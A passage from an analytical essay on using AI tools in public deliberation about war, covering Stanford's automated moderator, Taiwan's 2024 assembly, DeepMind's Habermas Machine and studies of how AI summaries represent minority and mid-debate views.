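ALLMEP has since run separate polls and dialogues with the Israeli and Palestinian general public. *It's Time 2026* (2026) reports that 74% of Israelis support or would accept regional normalisation together with a Palestinian state, and that 81% of Palestinians can accept such an agreement. The Israeli figure is hard to compare with Tel Aviv University's 29%, which covers only Jewish Israelis and concerns talks with the Palestinian Authority. ALLMEP's question also includes normalisation in the deal and counts people who would merely accept it. Both polls may be accurate, but an organiser looking for common ground has good reason to prefer ALLMEP's kind of question.

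A joint dialogue between the two publics would be a much harder test of the method. The Paris Peace Forum's *AI Pulse for Peace* (2025) describes cross-border dialogue as the project's long-term goal, and ALLMEP still calls it an aspiration.

### Using the safeguards when the enemy is absent

Most debates about war take place inside one country. An American panel on Iran, for example, would probably include no Iranians living under the bombing. Some of the safeguards would work in such debates without much change.

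The final vote is the easiest part to copy, since a panel could vote on AI-drafted statements with pencil and paper. To catch omissions, organisers could add to the ballot a few answers the software had rejected, or let any ten members restore one. They could also be as open about the AI as ALLMEP, which disclosed its use in the invitation and held question-and-answer sessions for sceptics. Konya and colleagues later published the models' names and the drafting instructions.

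Distinguishing between explaining and justifying would also help. A panel member who explains why Iran's government acts as it does can easily sound like its defender, and an AI moderator might treat explaining and justifying alike unless instructed not to.

Max-min agreement, which ranks statements by their support in the least supportive group, could protect minorities within the country by preventing a pro-war majority from presenting its own view as common ground. The groups might be supporters and opponents of the war, military families, and citizens with relatives on the other side. Organisers would have to fix the groups before anyone saw the statements, because someone who chose them afterwards could pick groups that produced the result they wanted.

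Max-min scoring would not protect people who are absent from the deliberation. If group 2 in the worked example were the enemy's population and were absent, statement A would score 90% and statement B 70%, so A would become the stronger consensus even though most of group 2 rejected it. Removing a group can raise a max-min score but never lower it. A proposal to bomb from a height that keeps American pilots safe but kills more Iranian civilians could win 90% support in every American group, and the final vote would confirm it.

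Review by both sides is the most important safeguard that a national debate would lack, and the substitutes are imperfect. Exiles from the other country know it and its language, but many left because they opposed its government, and they may support the war more than the people living through it do. Organisers could balance them with aid workers and scholars who have lived there recently, and ask all of them to check the questions, translations and draft statements.

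An anonymous online dialogue could in principle include people in the enemy country. ALLMEP was able to include people on both sides of a front line because it recruited through organisations it knew. A government that posted an open link would have no good way to tell an Iranian teacher from an Iranian intelligence officer, and the teacher would run a serious risk by answering.

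## Stanford's automated moderator

One participant in the Israeli–Palestinian dialogue wanted to speak to the others and see their faces. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform lets people do this by putting small groups on video, and it automates most of a moderator's work. Stanford researchers built it for deliberative polls, and more than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) lists 54 deliberations with at least 100 participants. None was about a war, and the closest topic was Canadian foreign policy, in 2021.

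### How a group runs without a moderator

A room usually holds 8 to 15 people for about an hour. Microphones stay off until someone clicks a button to request to speak. If nobody else is talking, that person has the floor for 45 seconds. Otherwise they join a queue that everyone can see, and go to the back after each turn. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, which pauses the speaker's clock. The developers also considered a weighted queue that shared time slightly more equally, but early tests showed a preference for the simple queue, which was more transparent.

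The agenda appears beside the video, with arguments for and against each proposal. The organisers have vetted these arguments. Any member can propose moving on, which starts a private poll. The group moves on if at least two people agree and they make up more than half of those who respond. If the group hasn't moved on by 120% of the allotted time, the platform closes the topic.

After 20 seconds of silence, the platform prompts everyone to speak. It also privately prompts anyone who has said nothing for about three minutes. Members can report each other for abuse or for straying off topic. The platform then polls everyone except the two people involved and passes the result to a human supervisor, who decides what to do.

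In the last 15 minutes, each member can write a question for the experts. The group ranks the questions, suggests how their authors could improve them, and ranks them twice more to choose two.

Nearly all of this follows fixed rules that an ordinary program with a clock could apply. AI transcribes the speech, scores remarks for toxicity, and tracks which vetted arguments the group has discussed least, so that the platform can sometimes ask a quiet member about a neglected one. Organisers can also use language models to draft agendas for experts to check and, since April 2025, to merge similar questions from different rooms. The platform doesn't summarise the discussion, correct false statements or take a position.

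### Comparisons with human moderators

The developers' first evaluation used a deliberative poll held in Japan in April 2020, in which 157 people discussed solar power in Tokyo. They compared surveys and participation records with those from an earlier in-person poll on a similar topic, led by human moderators. Participants were about equally satisfied with both polls, and there were early signs that women participated more equally online. But the two polls had different participants, and the software has changed a lot since. For example, the developers added the prompts about neglected arguments only in 2022.

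A Finnish trial in 2023 was much stronger. In *Good deliberation regardless of mode*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues randomly assigned 671 people to meet face to face with human moderators, on Zoom with human moderators, or on a platform with automated moderation. The groups discussed drug policy and fuel taxation and otherwise followed the same procedures. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings, and that an audio-only trial in Nepal in 2025 produced mostly similar results.

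This is good evidence that the software can replace human moderators without much effect on opinion, at least on topics like fuel tax. It doesn't show that the result was neutral, because a slanted briefing could have moved all three Finnish groups in the same direction. Fishkin and a colleague from his lab helped develop the platform and took part in the Finnish study.

The Nepalese groups probably received no prompts. A fault stopped the platform from showing any between February 2025 and February 2026, although its logs recorded them as shown. Groups may manage well enough without prompts, but anyone auditing a deliberation from that year by reading the logs would have wrongly concluded that the platform had encouraged quiet members to speak.

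Automation may also affect who agrees to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 Germans about taking part in deliberation run by humans or by AI, and report an "AI penalty". If people who distrust AI also tend to distrust the government's case for war, a panel with an automated moderator could lose sceptics before it begins.

### Taiwan's 2024 deliberation

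On 23 March 2024 Taiwan's government used the platform for a deliberation on how large online companies should use AI against deepfakes and false information. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, received 1,760 valid replies, and chose participants to match the population on age, gender and region. That afternoon 447 people met in 44 rooms, 12 of them for people who worked in digital industries. They spent about two hours in small groups and questioned experts.

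Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, says that after five hours of deliberation, a language model combined the rooms' ideas into one package. In Tang's account, more than 85% of participants were happy with it, and the resulting law had passed by July. In another talk, Tang says the model was TAIDE, which was developed in Taiwan, and that the other 15% "could live with it".

The ministry's report doesn't mention a vote on a package. It gives survey answers from before and after the event:

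| View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Large platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should heavily fine platforms that harm it by misusing AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

There may have been a separate vote as well, but participants already agreed on these questions when they arrived, and agreed slightly less when they left. Most of them also gave primary responsibility to both the platforms and the government, so the agreement was partly vague. The biggest change, which a headline figure of 85% doesn't show, was the loss of support for disclosing algorithms. The experts may have persuaded people that disclosure would help scammers, or something else may have changed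 their minds.

The speed let participants judge a combined text while they still remembered the discussion, and the ministry discussed the results with technology companies within a month. But it also left participants almost no time to find out what the other 43 rooms had said, so if the model dropped an idea from one room, people elsewhere had no way to notice. That risk may be acceptable for scam advertisements, which hardly anyone defends. On a question of war, it would be worth waiting a day so that participants could read the rooms' proposals before voting on a package.

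The sample also had gaps. About 88% of participants had a college education, and nobody came from Kinmen or Matsu, the Taiwanese islands closest to the Chinese coast. A deliberation about war with China would badly need residents of those islands.

### Where the power to steer remains

The platform only manages speaking turns, so it can't reword a remark, ask a loaded follow-up question or sum up the discussion in one side's favour. A person or language model that comments on the substance could do these things dozens of times an hour, and differently in each room. Alice Siu of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab said in a webinar that some human moderators add their own views even after training (Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Better than Human* (2025)).

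A moderator that leaves the substance alone may let groups miss important points. Participants in Taiwan gave the platform 8.47 out of 10 for letting everyone take part, but only 7.04 for how well the groups covered the important aspects of each topic. There were no human-moderated groups to compare them with, though.

The rules still give some people more influence than others. Prompts are private, so members can't see who else gets them. The moderator takes the neglected arguments from the agenda, so whoever wrote the agenda decides what a balanced discussion would include. If the agenda for a debate on bombing Iran omits the risk to Iranian civilians, no prompt will mention it.

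If only three members of a room answer the poll, two of them can also end the discussion for everyone. The order of topics affects how much time each one gets, because the platform divides the remaining time again at the start of each topic. If a group has 40 minutes for four topics of equal weight and the first three all run to the 120% limit, they take 12, 11.2 and 10.1 minutes, and the last gets 6.7. An organiser could therefore stay within the rules and still cut the time for "what happens after the bombing" by a third by putting it last.

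Human supervisors have the most power. They can watch a room without members seeing them, message or prompt individuals, stop someone from speaking, and force the result of a poll on whether to move on. The platform logs relevant interventions, which helps auditors. But if a defence ministry commissions the event, its staff shouldn't supervise it.

### Which questions reach the experts

In Philadelphia in 2003, someone asked the administration's spokesman a question, and that is how participants learned that al-Qaeda had no proven direct link to Iraq. Large online events produce far more questions than a panel can answer, so whoever chooses the questions has considerable influence.

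De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, audited the selection for 12 expert panels at earlier Stanford deliberations. They used a standard called justified representation. If a panel has time for k of the n questions proposed, any group of n/k participants with a shared concern deserves to have one question close to it. The audit looks for the largest group that the selection fails, and calculates

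α = c × k / n

where c is the size of that group. A group counts as failed if there is an unasked question that every member is closer to than any of them is to anything on the list. Suppose 60 people each propose a question and the panel can answer six. Ten people with a shared concern deserve a place. If 12 people wanted to ask about refugees and nothing on the list comes close, α is 1.2. The selection passes only if α is below 1.

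The human moderators' selections failed on six of the 12 panels. In the worst case, the selection failed to represent a group of about 60 of the 293 questions, though 27 would have been enough to earn a place. A random selection would have done better on that panel on average. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote 100 alternative lists for each panel. Its lists were on average more representative than the moderators' on ten panels, but their average score still failed on three. An algorithm that picked the best set from the participants' own questions passed on all 12 panels and did at least as well as GPT-4o's best list on nine.

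For deliberation about war, choosing from the participants' own questions seems clearly better, because a model then can't soften the wording. But finding the best set of questions can take too long at large events.

The audit has two weaknesses that matter for war. First, it judges how close a question is to the one each participant proposed by comparing their text. The researchers found that this measure separated duplicates from non-duplicates fairly well on pairs of questions from the website Quora, but they haven't checked it with participants. "How many civilians would the strikes kill?" and "How many civilians would the strikes save?" are similar sentences, so the audit might accept one in place of the other. Second, the audit doesn't check whether the questions put to experts are balanced between the sides. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), which proposes auditable ways to select the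 arguments in a deliberative poll, includes an evaluation of balance, and expert questions need a similar one.

The audit also probably starts too late, after participants have voted out most of the questions in their rooms. Eight of the panels came from an event with 706 participants, yet each drew on only 48 to 65 questions. If two people in every room of ten want to ask about civilian deaths, they could lose every vote, and their questions would never reach the audit.

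### Whether automation weakens citizens' skills

In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper for DemocracyNext, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) worry that citizens may lose skills such as listening, reasoning and facilitating when software runs the discussion. They compare these skills to muscles, which weaken without use. They judge a tool by whether people keep the ability once the tool is gone, as people who learn arithmetic on an abacus do. They think an AI moderator that decides who speaks and when would fail this test, and that democracies need more people who can guide a hard conversation.

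The same paper answers this well by noting that a professional facilitator who does all the work also leaves the group unable to run its own discussions. Private prompts could instead help citizens facilitate for themselves, and the paper cites Stanford's as an example. Stanford's groups also decide when to move on and which questions to send, which gives them some practice in self-government.

Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and the paper acknowledges that its reasoning often isn't backed by such tests. It cites an experiment in which people who had used AI for ten minutes on maths and reading tasks did worse once they lost it. But that AI helped with the thinking, unlike a speaking queue. The possible loss of skill seems a minor concern for a single panel on a war, but it would matter more if a country ran hundreds of panels and stopped training facilitators. Researchers could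 test this by having groups that had used either the software or a facilitator hold a final session with neither, and comparing the results.

### Grief, anger and testimony

DemocracyNext also asks how an AI would handle someone who bursts into tears, which it says is fairly common in deliberation. By default, the platform would prompt everyone after 20 seconds of silence, perhaps asking, "What are your thoughts on the proposal being discussed?" A human moderator would know to wait or suggest a break. Supervisors could step in, but they might be watching dozens of rooms.

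The time limit on each turn also favours people who can make a point quickly, even though members can take as many turns as they like. A veteran describing an ambush would get about 110 words before the clock ran out and, if eight people were waiting, would have to wait six minutes to continue. Yen-Ting Hsu, a Taiwanese practitioner who spoke alongside Siu, similarly objected that equal time does not give people an equal chance to persuade.

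Anger is also hard for software to judge. If the veteran repeated what soldiers had shouted, the word filter might flag it, and the platform would prompt the rest of the group to vote on the veteran's behaviour. A supervisor could dismiss the complaint afterwards, but the vote could still humiliate someone who had just described a friend's death.

Organisers can change many of these settings, including the length of turns and how long a silence triggers a prompt, and they can turn the queue off. It would probably be better still for the panel to hear testimony before the small groups meet, in a session with a human host and no speaking clock. The organisers should let people on each side of the question choose some of the witnesses, because a ministry that chose them all could shift the panel's views considerably without changing the software.

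## The Habermas Machine: AI that drafts group statements

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that Google DeepMind tested in 2023. Participants never talk to one another, and the software writes the text that the group adopts, whereas Stanford's platform leaves the content of a discussion to the participants. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the online forum LessWrong, the system has become the standard example of AI that improves group discussion. Its designers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, as they summarize him, proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

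### From private opinions to a group statement

The Habermas Machine works like a mediator who meets each person alone before proposing something to the whole group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe groups of about five people who spent roughly 15 minutes on each question. Each member first had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. A language model read all the opinions and drafted 16 group statements. A smaller model then used each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner before anyone saw a draft.

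The software ran this procedure several times, and the members then rated and ranked the winning drafts themselves. The same voting rule, applied to these real rankings, chose one statement to send back to the group. Each member criticised it in private. The software used the criticisms to draft revised statements, which the members ranked. Finally, they chose between the best original and the best revision.

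The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated as high quality, and the predicting model on those participants' rankings. Neither model checks facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. If a group in January 2003 had believed, as many Americans did, that some of the September 11 hijackers were Iraqi, the machine could have written that into a statement the whole group endorsed.

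### How the voting rule picks a winner

Suppose five people discuss whether their country should send troops to defend an ally under attack, and the software has drafted three statements:

- A: "We should send troops now."
- B: "We should not send troops."
- C: "We should stand by our ally while doing all we can to avoid a wider war."

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
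| Two supporters of sending troops | A | C | B |
| Two opponents | B | C | A |
| One undecided member | C | A | B |

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Three members prefer C to A, and three prefer C to B, so C wins even though only one person ranks it first.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others. With different rankings, A might beat B by 3–2, B might beat C by 4–1, and C might beat A by 3–2. The Schulze method then also counts indirect wins through a chain of statements, and gives each chain the strength of its weakest win. B's direct win over C has a strength of 4 votes, while C's only chain to B, through A, has a strength of 3, so C drops out. A's direct win over B and B's chain to A through C both have a strength of 3, so A and B tie and the organisers need a tie-break.

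According to *habermas machine*, the designers chose this method because it resists strategic voting and because near-identical drafts don't split the vote. The second property matters when a language model writes 16 drafts, many of them alike. But the method uses only the order of preferences, not how strongly the losers object. The max-min agreement used in the Israeli–Palestinian dialogue does take objections into account, because it scores a statement by its support in the least supportive group.

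The exact rule for combining members' predicted scores may matter less than one would expect. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) tested an earlier version of the system with three such rules, including one that considered only the least satisfied member. None produced the advantage it was designed for. A rule can only select from the available drafts, so the choice of rule makes little difference if the drafts are all similar compromises.

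### The comparison with human mediators

The experiments had 5,734 participants, all UK residents, and more than 2,400 of them supplied training data. Only 200 participants formed a representative sample, though *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes them all that way. The researchers recruited most of the others through an online crowdsourcing platform. The machine ran on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so the results are a poor guide to how a mediator built on a current model would perform.

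To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one person in each the mediator. They gave the mediators some training and promised them a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer on average (126 words against 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

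That is a modest lead over amateurs who had little practice, and it doesn't show how the machine compares with professional mediators. Neither side could revise its draft after criticism. The machine was much faster, though, writing its statements in seconds while the people took several minutes.

The evidence on fairness is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, outside judges gave the machine's statements higher ratings for "perceived fairness". In the full results, the 155 outside judges found the statements clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to reflect the writer's personal opinion. But they found no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

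### Changes of mind, and the minority's weight

Members preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of final choices. They might have liked the revision merely because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people, all of whom wrote criticisms. The machine used the criticisms in only some of the revised statements, and members ranked those statements higher, which is good evidence that the criticism stage is useful.

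The machine also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues scored each group by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five usually moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals about one switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

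In a comparison with 372 people, members read and rated one another's opinions without mediation and remained as divided as before. So the mediated process changed people's views in a way that reading opinions alone did not. The effect doesn't seem to require AI, because *habermas machine* reports that human mediators increased agreement by about as much. Whoever drafts the statement therefore has some influence over what members believe afterwards, as well as over what the group publishes.

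Members of the minority gained some influence through their criticisms. The researchers used a language model to place each text on a line between a plain "yes" and a plain "no" to the question. Minorities made up 29% of the members of divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements, matching their share, and 0.36 in the revised ones. But participants' own opinions moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. Majorities grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and minorities grew in 20% to 26%.

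The weight of 0.36 shows that the revised statements moved towards the minority's position, but not that they included the minority's reasons. For example, changing "send troops" to "support our ally" would move a statement towards the opponents without including any of their arguments. The measure is also rough, since a text's place on the line explains only 41% of the variation in how strongly its writer agreed with the proposal.

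### The virtual citizens' assembly

The 200 people in the representative sample met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits citizens' assemblies, selected them to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. Every group discussed the same nine questions, without the expert testimony that an assembly normally hears. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of them:

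| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Do more to encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Aim for net zero emissions by 2050 | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for the changes on prison and asylum. Opinion on rejoining the European Union did not change at all.

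On the asylum question, a minority position became a majority one after about 15 minutes of writing and voting, and nobody had heard a witness or an expert. A 12-point change on sending troops could easily reverse a panel's conclusion.

Tessler and colleagues looked for signs that the machine's bias had caused the changes. Groups whose statements leaned more towards a proposal did not move significantly further towards it. This is some evidence against an effect from slants that varied between groups, but it would not reveal a slant that affected every group equally, because there would be no unaffected groups to compare. Support rose for both asylum seekers and national pride, so the changes did not all favour one political side, which makes a simple partisan bias less likely.

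### No test on war

None of the assembly's nine questions concerned war or defence. The other four were about the retirement age, free childcare, rejoining the EU and whether the internet has been good for humanity. The other experiments drew on a list of about 5,500 questions. Some of these may concern defence, but Tessler and colleagues don't report separate results for those.

A language model wrote the questions, and researchers then removed those that might provoke offensive comments. For the 2022 version, Bakker and colleagues also removed questions that proposed violence against anyone and questions about what other countries should do. Those were sensible rules for an experiment with strangers recruited online. But if the later team kept these rules, they would have excluded questions a panel on war would face, such as "Should we bomb the missile sites?" and "Should our ally accept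 a ceasefire?"

The participants also knew that nothing depended on their answers. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues, who include several of the machine's designers, ask whether people would still take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. They note that members could misrepresent their opinions to pull the statement their way. An organised campaign for or against a war would have a strong motive to do this.

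### How a statement can hide a dispute

The designers trained the machine to write statements that people endorse, and vague statements may win endorsement easily. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, includes a scoring guide that separates support from quality for this reason. The guide gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of an ambiguous statement that may win high support.

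In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández objects more broadly that the design overvalues agreement, confines participation to private writing, and reduces people to producing and rating opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. When a political theorist asked whether the machine helps people reach agreement through argument, Tessler conceded that the method is "minimally deliberative" (The GovLab, *The Peacemaking Machine*, 2025).

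On many subjects a bland statement would only waste the group's time, but before a war it could do serious harm, because a government can quote it as evidence of unity. Statement C in the example above is compatible with sending 5,000 soldiers and with sending none. A minister could read it out on the day the troops left as evidence that the group supported sending them, even though two of the members who had endorsed it were opposed.

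In the 2003 poll on Iraq, for example, the participants in Philadelphia would probably have endorsed a statement that Iraq was a threat and that the US should work with its allies to deal with it. The poll's percentages clearly showed how far their support for an invasion depended on the Security Council's agreement, but the statement could easily have left that out.

A more candid draft for the five people discussing troops might read:

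"We all want our ally to survive and would all send ammunition, but we disagree about troops. Two of us would send them now, because the ally may fall without them. Two others would not, because sending them could draw us into a wider war. One would send them only after a vote in parliament."

No minister could present this draft as a mandate. It also shows parliament which disagreement it has to settle, and on what grounds. The Schulze method allows such a draft to win but doesn't reward candour. If members prefer to read that they agree, C will win.

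### Does vagueness win votes?

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this on data from the virtual assembly. (One of them, Michiel Bakker, also helped design the Habermas Machine.) More ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more neutral or lukewarm ones, although the researchers had expected ambiguity to help people agree. The share of people who disagreed changed only slightly, so vagueness seems to have weakened support without winning over opponents. Dong and colleagues also examined four large online consultations in Taiwan and Austria and found that ambiguous statements did not consistently win support from both sides.

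This is real evidence against the simplest form of the objection, but its relevance depends on how they measured ambiguity. They had a language model play people with various points of view, who judged whether a statement permitted a particular action and whether it prohibited it. The two answers give a value x of 1 if the statement permits the action, 0 if it prohibits it, and 0.5 if it does neither. With x̄ as the average over all the judges,

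ambiguity = 4 × x̄ × (1 − x̄)

and a statement's score is the average over many actions. Suppose the action is sending 5,000 troops, and three people think statement C permits it while two think C prohibits it. Then x̄ is 0.6 and the ambiguity is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

The candid draft would score even higher for ambiguity. It neither permits nor prohibits sending troops, so every careful reader would give it 0.5, and its ambiguity would be exactly 1. The measure therefore can't distinguish a statement that hides a dispute from one that reports it, and the finding doesn't show which kind of statement members would prefer.

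The simulated scores also correlated only moderately (0.48) with human judges' scores in the one test that compared them, which was on university speech rules. And every statement from the assembly had already won a vote, so the blandest drafts may have lost earlier. A better experiment would show the same group a vague draft and a candid one on the same question, and record which it chose.

### The designers' reply

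In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues argue that common ground can be something other than a shared opinion, such as a set of points that people accept for the purposes of the conversation, or a statement of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which can serve as the agenda for the next discussion. People may also accept an outcome they don't agree with because the process was fair. The designers warn that AI should not "collapse opinions into a forced perspective" or manipulate people into agreeing, and they want participants to remain able to reject whatever it drafts.

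This reply answers the claim that an AI mediator must hide dissent, but it is much less persuasive about the system the designers tested. The same software could write the candid draft about troops if instructed to. But the designers offer this as a possible use, and their example from their own experiments is a statement of shared values, of the form "We believe ABC". They haven't shown that a system trained to maximise endorsement would produce statements that set out disagreements, or that members would vote for them.

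An example in *habermas machine* shows that a statement can take a clear side and still conceal dissent. Five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The machine drafted a statement mainly against it and added a proposal none of them had made, that the government raise turnout without coercion. Four members ended up opposed to fining people who don't vote, and one still disagreed. A reader who saw only the group's statement would not know that someone disagreed or that the compromise came from the software. Not knowing the source would matter a great deal if the compromise were a new military option.

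The designers acknowledge that the problem could get worse in large groups, where optimising for endorsement "might lead to short, bland statements that say little of substance". One remedy they suggest is to divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then combine the tables' statements in two further stages. Anyone could inspect the statements at each stage, which is an advantage over one enormous summary. But if each table had one person who opposed a war, the views of those 100 people could disappear at the first stage, as a minority's questions can in Stanford's rooms.

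### Later systems

Of the other designs researchers have since tried, the most promising for a divided public produces several statements instead of one. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) selects statements that are each written for a group of people with similar views, and asks the model for "a single, clear stance" instead of a summary of many. The aim is to represent opinions in proportion to their support. If a panel on sending troops published five statements chosen this way, a view shared by a fifth of its members should appear in one of them.

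Other work still tries to find one statement that suits everyone. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) builds voting into the writing process, so that the members' predicted preferences shape a statement as the model produces it. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to pick a statement that "avoids extreme or polarizing framing". That instruction could be harmful in a debate about war, because many reasonable people might want the record to include a polarizing sentence such as "This war is wrong and we should not fight it".

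*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and gives each person an AI representative that deliberates for them, because reading and writing take so much time. This would let far more people take part. But citizens who left the arguments to software would not weigh the reasons for a war themselves, which is the main point of asking them to deliberate.

Organisers could reduce the danger of false unity without a new system. In the Habermas Machine experiments, every member already rated, before and after the discussion, how far they agreed with a plain position such as "We should send troops". A panel could print those ratings above the group's statement and always release the two together. If three of the five members supported sending troops and two opposed it, readers would see that split before the sentence about standing by an ally.

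## Tests of whether AI summaries leave out minority views

Contributors to a large consultation can't check a summary as easily as a group of five can check its joint statement, so researchers have begun comparing summaries with all the contributions. So far they have found that AI summaries cover unusual views a little less well than common ones, and that some models largely leave out what people say in the middle of a long debate.

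### A test with 3,000 opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions, none of them about going to war. A separate group of 300 people answered each question. Half the questions offered two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees fleeing war or persecution. The others were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives.

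Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of batches of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one question, read a summary and rated from 1 to 5 how well it reflected their perspective. They also rated how informative and balanced it was, and how much they would approve of policymakers using it.

Having people check every summary against every opinion would be far too expensive, so the researchers trained a small language model to predict human ratings. This "judge" takes the question, one person's opinion and the summary, and gives four scores between 0 and 1. To test a summary of 300 opinions, the researchers ran the judge once for each opinion. On ratings held back from training, its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model they tried. This is a clear improvement, but the correlation is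 still only moderate. The judge is useful for averages over hundreds of opinions, but it can't reliably show whether a summary represented a particular person.

The researchers used the judge to compare 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62. They rose as the batch grew from 10 opinions to about 100 and then levelled off.

### How far minority views fell behind

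The researchers defined a minority in two ways. First, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two topics, tariffs and AI, and asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. For those who said yes, scores for how well the summaries represented them were up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. Second, they used software to pick out the tenth of opinions least like others on the same side or topic. Representation scores for these opinions were 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI.

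The second method gave an average gap of 0.036 across all ten questions, and every model's gap was between 0.031 and 0.040. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had a gap of about 0.001, so chance can't explain the result. The gap is not large, though. One point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 on the judge's scale, so the average gap was about 0.3 points on the raters' scale and the largest was about 0.6.

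Neither definition quite captures what people usually mean by a minority view. Some people who feel outnumbered are not, and the two methods picked out mostly different people. The software also looked for unusual reasons within each side, so it could pass over someone on the losing side who gave the usual arguments. It did pick out a person who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, a detail that a summary of 1,000 opinions can reasonably omit. Part of the gap would appear in anyone's summary. But in a consultation about war, the unusual reason may be the one officials most need, such as a reservist's warning that a call-up would leave the local hospital without surgeons.

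### Speaking in the middle of a debate

The same study names "order bias" as one of the faults it found, but its own test of order doesn't support this. The researchers gave two models lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and found no consistent advantage for comments at any point in the list.

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, found a strong effect in a different setting. They had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006 (1,242 speeches). A separate model reconstructed what each speaker had said from the summary alone, and the researchers measured how closely each reconstruction matched the original speech. Three experts checked a sample of the reconstructions and judged 96% accurate.

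This method catches errors that ordinary measures mostly miss. In a made-up debate about office spending, John wants more money for doughnuts and Paul calls that a waste. When a summary swapped their positions, a standard similarity score fell only from 0.79 to 0.72, while the speaker-by-speaker score fell from 0.77 to 0.50.

The regression coefficients that Cunningham and colleagues publish imply the following average scores for the first speech in a debate, one in the middle and the last:

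| Model | One step: first | Middle | Last | In stages: first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

These are similarity scores, so 0.17 doesn't mean that 17% of a speech appears in the summary, but they still differ a lot by speaking order. Claude Sonnet 4 represented a speaker in the middle much less well than the first speaker, while GPT-5 was fairly even. The small models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the end of the debate and left out many of the middle speakers.

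To summarize in stages, the model first condensed each speech under fixed headings: the issue, the speaker's position, their arguments and their proposals. It then summarized the material under each heading across all speeches and wrote the final text from those summaries. This method treated speakers much more evenly, but partly by lowering the scores of those who spoke first. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the first speaker's score fell by 0.09 and the middle speaker's rose by only 0.03.

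The two studies probably disagree about order because they measured different things. In the study of opinions, a view counts as represented if the summary expresses it, no matter who held it. If 40 people make the same point, overlooking the ten in the middle of the list hardly affects the result. In a parliamentary debate, each speaker needs a separate mention. An argument made by only one person is similarly lost if the model overlooks that person, so the reassuring result for long lists of comments may not apply to it. Neither study tested this by moving a rare argument to different places in the list.

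### Languages and parties

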